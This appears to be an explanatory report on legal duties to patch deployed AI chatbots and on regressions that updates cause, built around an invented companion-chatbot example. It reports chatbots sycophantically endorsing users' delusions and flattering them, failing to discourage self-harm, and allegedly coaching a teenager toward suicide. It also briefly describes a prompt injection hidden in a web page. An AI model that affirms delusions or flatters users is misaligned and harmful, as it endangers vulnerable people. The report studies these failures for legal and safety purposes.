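# Legal duties to patch deployed AI models, and the behavioral regressions that updates cause

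## What is updated in a deployed AI model, and why a fix can change other behavior

After releasing an AI model, its provider (the company that develops and supplies it) may retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust the filters around it or move it to different hardware, often without a noticeable interruption. An *update* is any such change to a deployed system. A *patch* is an update intended to remove a known flaw. A *regression* is a behavior that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it.

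Consumer and product law increasingly requires suppliers to patch what they sell, and from 9 December 2026 a missing safety update can lead to liability under EU law. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the faulty line and change it, but a flaw in an AI model's behavior often can't be traced to a single line of code. Fixing it can also change other behavior that nobody thought to test.

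### A chatbot that encourages delusions

Suppose a provider runs a companion chatbot, which people talk to for company and comfort, as an app. The provider also sells access to other firms, and one of them (usually called an *integrator*) has built the chatbot into a wellbeing service. Some months after launch, the provider receives complaints that when users describe delusional beliefs, such as that strangers are sending them coded messages, the chatbot agrees and elaborates. The provider now has to fix it.

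The company is invented, but real chatbots have this problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which long conversations with a chatbot left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. "Sycophantic" here means tending to flatter users and agree with them. In the conversations studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. One user read that their idea was the kind of thing that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

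Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test, *DelusionEval*, from 589 conversation histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They replayed each conversation up to a message from the user and had a different model write the next reply. A judging model then scored that reply for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion. Replies from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo showed delusion-related behaviors 32.3% of the time. The rate was about 50% for two later models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a newer version can evidently be worse than the one before it. For the still later GPT-5.4, the rate was 15.6%.

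These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the team deliberately picked harmful conversations. The judging method was also only 77.9% accurate against human annotations. Perhaps more troubling for a companion product, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in suicidal users rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the team put 350 earlier messages before the test conversation. A provider that tests its fix only on short exchanges could miss the conditions in which the flaw is worst.

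### The layers of a deployed system

Users see a chatbot as one product, but it has several parts, and the provider must decide where to make a change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes into model, system and surface layers.

The *weights*, at the bottom, are the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, and further training changes them. The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that the supplier places before whatever the user types. *Classifiers* are separate models that screen the user's input or the chatbot's output and can block either. Retrieval components fetch documents for the model to draw on, and tools let it search the web or run programs. Abraham and Bucknall put all of these except the weights in the system layer. Their surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface through which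 other companies' software calls the model.

Routing determines which model answers a message. In 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The Decoder reported that the switch happens message by message and is obvious only to users who ask about it.

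A deployed model's behavior also depends on its serving settings, which include the hardware, the amount of computation allowed for each answer, and the numerical precision of the weights. Storing each weight with fewer digits saves memory and can affect the answers. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI served an openly released OpenAI model in a disclosed 4-bit format, while Groq, another host, served the same weights without disclosing the precision. Users can mistake a serving fault for a change in the model itself. In August and September 2025, users noticed worse answers from Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates one of the bugs responsible from August 5 to September 4. InfoQ (2025) traced the episode to three bugs in infrastructure, routing logic and the compilation of code for the chips.

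The layers differ in how long a change lasts and how much of the system it affects. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of adapting a trained model by these and other criteria. Retraining permanently alters the whole model, whereas an instruction or a retrieved document may last for a single request. The taxonomy excludes output filters because they constrain what reaches the user without modifying the model. A provider may well change several layers at once. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that, to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, it retrained its default model, rerouted sensitive conversations and added reminders to take breaks.

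Who can make the change depends on how the model reaches its users. In its own app, the companion's provider controls every layer and can change any of them for everyone at once. In the wellbeing service, the integrator writes the system prompt, connects its own documents and tools, and chooses which version of the model to call, while the provider controls the weights, its own filters and most serving settings. A cloud company between the two may add its own layer. For example, Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. If the provider had instead published the weights for download, anyone running a copy would control all the layers, and the provider could release a corrected version but could not install it for them.

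A complaint that names only "the companion" therefore omits much of what an engineer needs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It concluded that to fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, the channel through which the person reached it, and the location. Most of the reporting systems collect the model's name, but they collect the rest only as free text or not at all.

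### Why a fix can change other behavior

Ordinary software also has regressions, and its bugs can be hard to find. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming assistant, so that a session left idle for over an hour would discard the model's older reasoning once. A coding mistake made it discard that reasoning again at every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful. The bug got through code review and automated tests, and according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, confirming the cause took the company more than a week. But the cause was a specific coding mistake, which engineers could correct without changing anything the model had learned.

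The companion's tendency to agree with delusions has no single location in the model. Every reply is computed from a great many shared weights, so training the model to give better replies also changes weights used in answers about medicine, grief or train times. Developers can measure the effect on the replies they test, but they cannot determine the effect on all the others by inspecting the weights.

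*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that training five models to sound warmer also made them less accurate. The researchers took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer tone while trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the result. Error rates rose on all four sets of factual questions, including by 8.6 percentage points for medical knowledge and 4.9 points for trivia. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, compared with 7.43 points on questions with no personal context.

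The warm models scored about the same as before on two widely used tests, one of broad knowledge and one of mathematical reasoning, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A provider that ran only these checks would have concluded that it had changed nothing but the tone.

Retraining alone did not explain the increase in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models to give cold, concise replies instead, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This is mildly encouraging for the companion's provider, because making the model less warm might also make it agree less with false beliefs, although it would remove some of what people came to the product for. The experiment shows that seemingly separate traits can be linked in a model, but it did not involve repairing a flaw,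 so it does not establish how often real patches go wrong.

Changing only the system prompt can also cause regressions. The preprint of the same study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a test in which two models were asked for warmth through the system prompt. The effect was weaker and less consistent than with training, but errors still rose by as much as 14 points for one model and 12 for the other when users stated false beliefs. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After complaints, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

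### Security vulnerabilities, harmful behavior and loss of quality

Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw" as any condition or behavior that allows a violation of a written or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. That definition is sensible for a reporting form, but the law is narrower, and different statutes cover different kinds of flaw.

A security vulnerability involves an attacker. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act defines it as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". A companion chatbot would have one if a stranger could make it reveal a user's earlier conversations by hiding text in a web page it reads.

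A product that encourages a user's delusions does harm in ordinary use, without any attacker. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), fits this case better. It treats a product as defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and the damage it covers includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health".

Loss of quality is the mildest of the three and probably the most common complaint. For example, the companion may forget names after an update, or its conversation may become stilted. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Content Directive requires digital services to have the qualities and performance that are normal for their type and that a consumer may reasonably expect.

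These categories of flaw partly overlap. The consumer rules list security among the qualities they cover, and courts consider cybersecurity requirements when assessing whether a product is defective. The distinction still matters in practice, because a duty worded to cover security vulnerabilities would not require anyone to fix a companion chatbot's replies to delusional users. A patch can also fix one kind of flaw but cause another, as when a chatbot that no longer endorses delusions also stops discussing religion.

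### Snapshots, aliases and the age of the evidence

Suppose the companion's provider retrains the model, producing a new *snapshot*, a fixed version of the model with its own identifier. The flawed snapshot dates from March and the repaired one from June. The provider's app calls the model by an *alias* rather than by either identifier. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. When the provider moves the alias from the March snapshot to the June one, every user of the app gets the patch at once. Aliases can move often. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, the name "deepseek-chat", which the Chinese developer DeepSeek offers to its customers, stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

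The integrator's staff carefully tested the March snapshot and set their software to keep calling it, a practice known as *version pinning*. This protects their service from unexpected changes in June but leaves the flaw in place.

In June, a woman tells the chatbot that her former partner is following her. This is true, but the chatbot gently suggests that the feeling may be a symptom. The March snapshot had taken her seriously, so this is a regression. If her message were in a test set, it would count as a *negative flip*, a case that the old version passed and the new one fails. The provider's average score on delusions could still improve a great deal, either because the average hides her case or because the test includes no case like it.

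On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with a patch much like the companion's. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with that of August 15. On a deliberately difficult test involving signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of replies free of disallowed content rose from 0.273 to 0.926. The test did not exist when the August version launched, so nobody could have seen the low score then. Most other scores rose too, but a few fell slightly. The score on extremism went from 0.933 to 0.925, and accuracy on a set of short factual questions went from 0.46 to 0.44. The addendum gives no margins of error, and differences that small may be due to chance. OpenAI published the comparison 24 days after the update, on October 27.

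The public often cannot tell which version of a model a published safety result describes. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had evaluated, which the researchers scored as a partial success. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a *silent update* if it affects behavior and the provider does not disclose it with a version and a date.

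The companion's provider therefore has two conflicting obligations. It must promptly change a chatbot that it knows is harming people, but it must also test the new version properly, because its safety evidence covers only the March snapshot. Testing the June snapshot takes time, during which users remain exposed to the known danger. Releasing it sooner gives them a model that the safety evidence does not cover. The provider could release a filter or a rewritten system prompt within days while the retraining continues, but that would also be an update that the March results do not cover.

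## Liability for harm caused by a missing or faulty update

From 9 December 2026, the companion's provider could owe compensation in the European Union if it leaves the flaw in place and a user is harmed, or if its patch harms someone else. Both liabilities come from Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability directive and which member states must write into their own laws. The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have excluded products launched on the 9th.

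The liability is strict. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

### Whether a hosted chatbot is a product

The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), lists software as a product in Article 4(1). Under recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, this applies whether the software runs on the buyer's device or on a distant server, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

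However, the directive does not cover services "as such", which creates a problem for anything that runs on the provider's own servers. Software supplied as a service counts as a product, but a service that a company performs using software does not. No court has yet ruled on how to tell the two apart under the new rules.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes deciding whether software is a product or a service by asking who is using it. Someone who buys a car uses a product, while someone who takes a taxi buys a service, even if the cars are identical. The Institute, a non-profit that studies European law, offers four criteria: who chose this software for the purpose, who decides when it runs, who supplies the input, and who first checks the output. For a companion chatbot, the answer to all four is the user.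 The Institute gives the example of a lonely person whose companion chatbot recommends suicide, and treats that chatbot as a product.

The wellbeing service from the previous section is less clear. If the integrator offers the chatbot in its own app, the same reasoning makes the app a product and the model one of its components. If it instead employs counselors who consult the model and then advise clients themselves, the case resembles another of the Institute's illustrations, in which a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer. The system is a product when the patient sues its developer, but the hospital has provided a service, so a claim against the hospital usually needs a different legal basis.

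A provider might also argue that its chatbot only supplies information, which recital 13 excludes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful health advice in a newspaper. The Institute would limit that exception to content that software merely displays. Its example is a recipe for a horseradish poultice to treat a skin complaint, with a typing error that changes the treatment time from eight minutes to eight hours. A platform that shows another person's post containing the error is in the same position as the newspaper. If an AI system writes the recipe itself, its own functioning has caused the injury. The companion writes all its replies, so on this view the exception would not help its provider.

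These proposals are sensible, but the Institute calls them tentative, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. If the Court decides that hosted chatbots are services, the Institute sees two fallback arguments. A claimant could sue the provider as the manufacturer of the software behind the service, relying on a 2001 case about a defective fluid that one Danish hospital made and another used. Or the claimant could argue that the hosted part is a "related service" that belongs to the downloaded app. The Institute is not sure that either argument would succeed.

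### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it launched the product. A kettle maker, for example, is not liable for a fault that a repair shop introduced. Article 11(1)(c) keeps this defense, which would help software companies a great deal because many of their faults arrive in later updates.

Article 11(2) therefore removes the defense when the defect is due to any of four causes within the *manufacturer's control*: a connected digital service, software (including updates), "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety", or a substantial modification of the product.

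The test for control is easy to meet. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it supplies an update or component, or authorizes another company to do so. It also has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", even if it has never supplied one. The companion's provider meets this test for as long as it runs the model on its own servers. On this wording, the provider could be liable even after announcing the end of support if it can still change the model.

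Control also affects the date at which a court judges the product. Under Article 7(2)(e), courts must consider when the product went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control after that, when the control ended. The provider of a hosted chatbot still controls it, so a court can apply the safety expectations of the day of the injury. For example, if the public comes to expect between March and September that companion chatbots will not endorse delusions, a model that met expectations in March could be defective in September even if it has not changed.

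It is less certain how far the missing-update rule reaches beyond security. Recital 51 is mainly about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and the European Law Institute connects the rule with the security updates that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. The companion's flaw is not a security flaw, but the article refers to safety in general, and a recital cannot override an article. The question may not matter much for a product that consists entirely of software, because a defect in the model is due to software within the manufacturer's control, which is enough by itself to remove the defense.

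According to Recital 51, the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades", so a user who has suffered no harm cannot use it to demand a fix. But it gives providers a financial reason to patch, because a provider that leaves a dangerous flaw alone pays for the injuries that follow. Under Article 15, neither the provider's terms of service nor national law can limit what the provider owes to the injured person.

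### Limits, defenses and presumptions

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property (unless the owner uses it only for work), and the destruction or corruption of private data. Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognized, which under recital 21 means certified damage that affects the person's general health and could require treatment.

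The directive does not cover much of the harm a bad update does. A user who loses savings on a business plan that the companion praised has suffered a purely financial loss, which is excluded. So are distress that falls short of illness, and discrimination and breaches of privacy by themselves. If an update merely makes the companion duller or worse at arithmetic, nobody has a claim under the directive. The integrator can't use it to recover lost business.

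Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one, including an update, exists or comes later. This largely answers the worry that a provider who releases a patch is admitting that the old version was defective. The June patch alone would not prove that the March snapshot was defective, but the word "sole" means a claimant could still use the patch as evidence alongside the complaints and the provider's own test scores. Courts must also consider any recall or similar safety measure, although under recital 34 such a measure should not by itself create a presumption of defectiveness.

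The manufacturer also has a defense if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company's own ignorance does not excuse it. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge at launch "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the defense ends once the defect becomes discoverable, although a manufacturer might read the "or" in the article as letting it choose the launch date. The companion's defect would be discoverable no later than the first credible complaints.

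The claimant has the burden of proof, which could be hopeless for someone trying to show what went wrong inside a model that only the provider can examine. Articles 9 and 10 reduce the burden in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Recital 42 includes documents that the company has to compile for the purpose.
- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
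- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require the claimant to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. The rule on obvious malfunctions probably helps less with chatbots than with exploding bottles because, as the European Law Institute observes, applying it requires some idea of what the product should never do. A reply that recommends suicide seems to qualify as an obvious malfunction, but one that goes along with an odd belief may not.

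### A provider that knows about the flaw and does nothing

Suppose the companion chatbot launches in March 2027, so the new rules apply. In May the provider receives and reads complaints about delusions but changes nothing. In September a man who has spent weeks discussing coded messages with the chatbot enters hospital with psychosis.

His medical records would establish a kind of damage the directive covers. To show a defect, he would argue that the public is entitled to expect a companion not to reinforce delusions. The court would have to consider the needs of the product's intended users, who here include lonely and distressed people. A notice that replies may be inaccurate would not protect the provider, because under recital 31 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

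The provider could not argue that the defect arose after launch, because the flaw was in the model from the beginning and the software has stayed within the provider's control. After the complaints in May, the provider could hardly claim that the flaw was undiscoverable.

The claim is most likely to fail on causation. The man may have been falling ill before he opened the app. Harm from software often occurs through a person's own decisions, and the European Law Institute points out that national law determines whether the causal link is close enough. The presumption about typical damage would help him if the court accepted that psychosis is a typical result of a chatbot endorsing delusions. Under Recital 47, the court would base that judgment primarily on similar cases, and so far there have been few. A court may also reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, though treating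 a delusion as fault would be harsh.

The man does not have to prove what the provider knew, so it could be liable even if it had received no complaints. But the complaints undermine the state-of-knowledge defense. They would also help him in a negligence claim under national law, which the directive still allows, because evidence that the company ignored a known danger would be central to that claim.

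### A patch that causes a different injury

Suppose instead that the provider releases the retrained snapshot in June. The woman whose former partner really is following her reads in its response that her fear may be a symptom. She decides not to call the police, and a week later he attacks her.

The provider cannot defend itself by showing that the March version would have taken her seriously. That would only prove that the update introduced the defect, and Article 11(2)(b) expressly covers updates. The attacker's guilt does not reduce what the provider owes either, because Article 13(1) rules out reducing liability on the ground that a third party contributed to the damage. She would still have to show that the reply influenced her decision, and that national law treats the attack as a consequence of it.

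The parties would probably argue hardest about whether the June model is defective. The provider would point out that the model protects far more people than it fails. According to the European Law Institute, it is disputed whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, and will remain so until the Court of Justice decides. If they may, a large average improvement counts in the provider's favor. If not, the court would ask only whether the public may expect a companion not to talk a frightened woman out of a justified fear. The Institute also warns that nobody is entitled to absolute safety and that software errors are largely unavoidable. One bad reply therefore does not prove a defect, although a pattern of them might.

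The state-of-knowledge defense looks weak here too. Researchers have already shown that retraining a model to change its tone can increase its errors on other subjects, and a few true reports of stalking in the test set would probably have revealed the problem. The woman could ask the court to order the provider to disclose any comparison it made between the March and June snapshots, and having made none would not help the provider's case.

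The directive contains no grace period, so a provider can be liable for harm that occurs while it carefully tests a patch. If another user becomes ill while the June snapshot is still in testing, that user can claim as well. Temporarily blocking the most dangerous conversations would reduce the provider's exposure, but could also create liability if the block cut off someone in a crisis.

A person harmed through the wellbeing service's app can claim the full amount from either the integrator, as manufacturer of the app, or the provider, as manufacturer of a component. The provider is not liable if the defect is attributable to the integrator's design or instructions, such as a system prompt telling the model never to contradict a client. An integrator that substantially modifies the model outside the provider's control counts as a manufacturer of the modified model. But if the provider sells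 retraining as a feature of its API, it has arguably consented to the modification, which keeps the modification within its control.

The two companies can share the cost between themselves by contract. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises businesses to check whether contracts clearly specify who is responsible for safety-related updates.

### Models already on the market

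Every chatbot available in Europe at the start of December 2026 went on the market before the new rules applied, so under Article 21 the 1985 directive continues to govern these products. That directive has no rule about missing updates, and it remains unclear whether it covers software.

A later update can bring such a model under the new rules. Under Recital 39, a substantially modified product counts as a new product. Recital 40 applies this to software updates and to an AI system's continuous learning, and dates the new product from the modification. If the companion had launched in March 2026 and its provider substantially modified it in February 2027, the new rules should apply from February 2027. Broadly, a *substantial modification* is an unforeseen change to what the product does that also alters or increases its risks. A small correction to the system prompt would presumably leave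 the companion under the 1985 directive.

The argument is slightly weak because the directive's scope depends on when a product was first made available, and no article explicitly applies that test to a modified version of an older product. The link appears only in the recitals. Courts will probably accept the argument, since the alternative would leave a completely transformed model under rules from 1985. They may also have to decide whether replacing the model behind an alias modifies the old product or launches a new one. The directive provides no specific test for this.

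Substantial modification also affects how long liability lasts. Claims expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. A substantial modification restarts the period for the modified product, but smaller updates do not. If the companion launched in March 2027 and was substantially modified in June 2030, claims over the modified version would expire in June 2040. Whether a change is substantial depends on what it did, even if the provider calls it minor to avoid restarting the period.

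Injured people must also meet a shorter deadline by suing within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Silent updates could delay that day considerably, because a user who doesn't know the model changed may not connect the harm to the update.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI liability directive

Member states were slow to implement the directive. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished too. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, on the German technology site ifun.de, that the Bundestag passed its law in October. The law takes effect on 9 December. Northern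 Ireland has to implement the directive by the same date, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*.

A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, an injured user there would have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

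The national laws will also differ a little, although the directive generally forbids both stricter and weaker rules. Finland will continue to exclude the state-of-knowledge defense, which the directive permits, so a provider there could be liable for a flaw that nobody could have discovered. Germany keeps the defense except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have drafted rules that would ease the burden of proof at a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. Each country also sets its own rules on compensation for pain and suffering.

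In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims over AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, and that center-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. For now, claims outside the product liability directive depend mostly on national law.

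### Reform proposals in the United Kingdom

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 implements the EU's original directive and still provides strict liability for defective products in the UK. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* explains that the Act supplements the law of negligence. Whether the Act covers software that a company supplies online is uncertain. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) made that one of the first questions for its review.

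The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes that software and AI systems should be products however the supplier delivers them. Its *Product liability* page lists other proposals that closely resemble the EU rules, including compensation for destroyed data and a rebuttable presumption of defect in exceptionally difficult cases. The ten-year limit on claims would restart after a producer substantially modified a product. The Commission also proposes a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm, which would matter a great deal to people injured by a companion chatbot.

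The list contains no explicit equivalent of Article 11(2). The existing defenses would remain, adapted for digital products. One is that the defect did not exist when the producer supplied the product. If the Commission left that wording unchanged, a British provider could argue that the defense covers a fault introduced by a later update. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and any change to the Act would come after that.

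### Post-sale duties and chatbot lawsuits in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarizes this law in "restatements" that courts often follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) contains two rules about dangers that emerge after a sale.

Section 10 makes a seller liable for failing to warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. A reasonable seller would do so if it knows or should know of a substantial risk; it can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it; a warning can reach them and they can act on it; and the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them. Section 11 is much narrower. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order made under a statute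 or regulation requires the recall, or the seller volunteers to carry one out, and in either case the seller then fails to act reasonably.

The companion's provider would meet most of the conditions for a duty to warn. It has an account for each user and can show a message on the screen. However, a person in the middle of a delusion may well be unable to act on such a message. Under these sections the provider would owe its users a warning but not a repair, whereas the EU directive makes it pay for the consequences of not repairing. An American claimant might avoid this limitation by arguing that a hosted chatbot is supplied anew in every session. The ordinary rules on defective design would then apply to each conversation, including those after the complaints.

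The European Law Institute reports that the Third Restatement has not gained widespread acceptance and that most states apply the strict liability rule from an earlier restatement. Both restatements define products as tangible things, but courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

Several thousand lawsuits over social media, chatbots and similar products rely on these theories, usually pleading both strict liability and negligence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, coached him. They plead defective design and failure to warn. They also allege that OpenAI let the conversations continue even though its own moderation system flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm. OpenAI has denied responsibility and argued that the boy misused the product.

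Plaintiffs suing social media companies make the same kind of argument. In *Dowey v. Meta*, parents whose children died by suicide after sexual extortion on Instagram blame the company's "repeated refusals to implement affordable, available, and identified safety features". The word "identified" is important because the parents have a stronger case if Meta knew of a fix and declined to make it than if the parents thought of one afterwards.

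Early results have been somewhat encouraging for claimants. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a companion chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its replies. The parties later agreed to settle. In the *K.G.M.* case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective or negligent design and for failure to warn. That case concerned social media platforms, and courts disagree about how far a federal statute protects companies that distribute other people's content. A chatbot provider would find it harder to rely on that protection because its own model writes the replies. Few of these cases have reached a final appeal, and many have settled without resolving the legal questions.

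## Laws that require suppliers to provide updates

Two parts of EU law require suppliers to release patches. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix security vulnerabilities, and those that fail can face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Consumer contract law requires sellers of digital services to keep them at the standard that the contract promises and the customer can reasonably expect. The Product Liability Directive makes providers pay for injuries caused by an unpatched flaw, but it does not require anyone to release a patch.

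### Fixing security vulnerabilities

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software whose foreseeable use involves a data connection to a device or network. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under Part II of Annex I, manufacturers must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", taking account of the risk. They must also test the product's security regularly, supply security updates free of charge (except for some tailor-made business products) and publish a description of each vulnerability once a fix is available. They can delay the description until users have had a chance to install the fix, but never disclosing the vulnerability would breach the Act.

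The Act does not define "without delay" in days, and the remedy does not have to be a patch. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) compares several devices. If attackers can remotely take over a smart home hub, its manufacturer may have to issue a patch immediately. If a router contains flawed code that never runs, its manufacturer can remove the code in the next regular release. If an attacker would have to break a printer's seal and solder wires to its circuit board, advice to users may be enough. The companion's provider could respond to an attack through web pages by switching off browsing while it works on a better fix.

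According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the testing duty requires manufacturers to review whether new threats call for new tests, not simply repeat the same ones at intervals. This matters for chatbots because attackers can easily reword an attack that a fixed test set already contains.

### Support periods and older versions

The duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts for the *support period*. Article 13(8) sets a minimum of five years for most products. A product that people will probably use for only three years needs just three years of support, while one with a longer expected life needs longer support. The manufacturer chooses the period, documents its reasons and tells buyers the month and year in which support ends. For the companion, the product is presumably the app together with the model behind it, so five years of support would cover many snapshots.

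Some of these rules suit downloadable files better than hosted models. Article 13(9) requires suppliers to keep each security update available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. If a hosted model's June snapshot fixes a vulnerability and a September snapshot replaces it, it is unclear whether the supplier must keep the June snapshot available.

Article 13(10) lets a manufacturer stop fixing older versions of its software once it has released a substantially modified one. Users must be able to move to the latest version free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware and software. The manufacturer's other duties, such as having a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, still apply to the older versions.

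The meaning of "extra costs" matters to any business that has pinned a version. Suppose the provider also sells the companion as software that the integrator installs on its own servers. Commission guidance counts new hardware, replacement infrastructure and fundamental changes to the operating environment as extra costs. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, reports that ordinary testing and configuration do not count. The integrator would therefore have to pay for its own re-evaluation of the new version or go without security fixes. The article also does not cover a new version that runs properly but gives worse answers.

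According to Schutzwerk, the Act's main requirements apply to products launched before 11 December 2027 only if they are substantially modified after that date. Software counts as on the market from the day its manufacturer first offers it, and smaller updates do not change that date. The provider of a companion app launched in March 2027 could therefore release modest updates for years without having a duty under the Act to fix vulnerabilities. Letting the app send email might end the exemption, because it would create new opportunities for attackers.

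### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The reporting rules came into force earlier, on 11 September 2026. An *actively exploited vulnerability* is one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. A manufacturer that learns of one must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

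The first deadline starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the vulnerability in its own product. If a researcher publishes a method for extracting conversations from the companion, the provider doesn't have to report anything until its logs show that a stranger has used the method to read users' conversations. Taking two months to retrain the model would not by itself breach the deadline for the final report, but a temporary filter would count as a mitigating measure and start the 14 days, so the report might be due well before the retrained model is ready.

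Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty covers products already on the market. The duty also continues after the support period ends, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A provider may therefore have to report an attack on a product it no longer has to fix.

### Browser chatbots and installed apps

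On 27 July 2026, the European Commission approved more than 80 pages of guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to look to it. Formal adoption would follow once all language versions were ready, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

The guidance excludes a large share of chatbots. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, remote access alone does not make a program running on a company's servers a product. An installed phone app is a product, but a web application used only through a browser usually is not.

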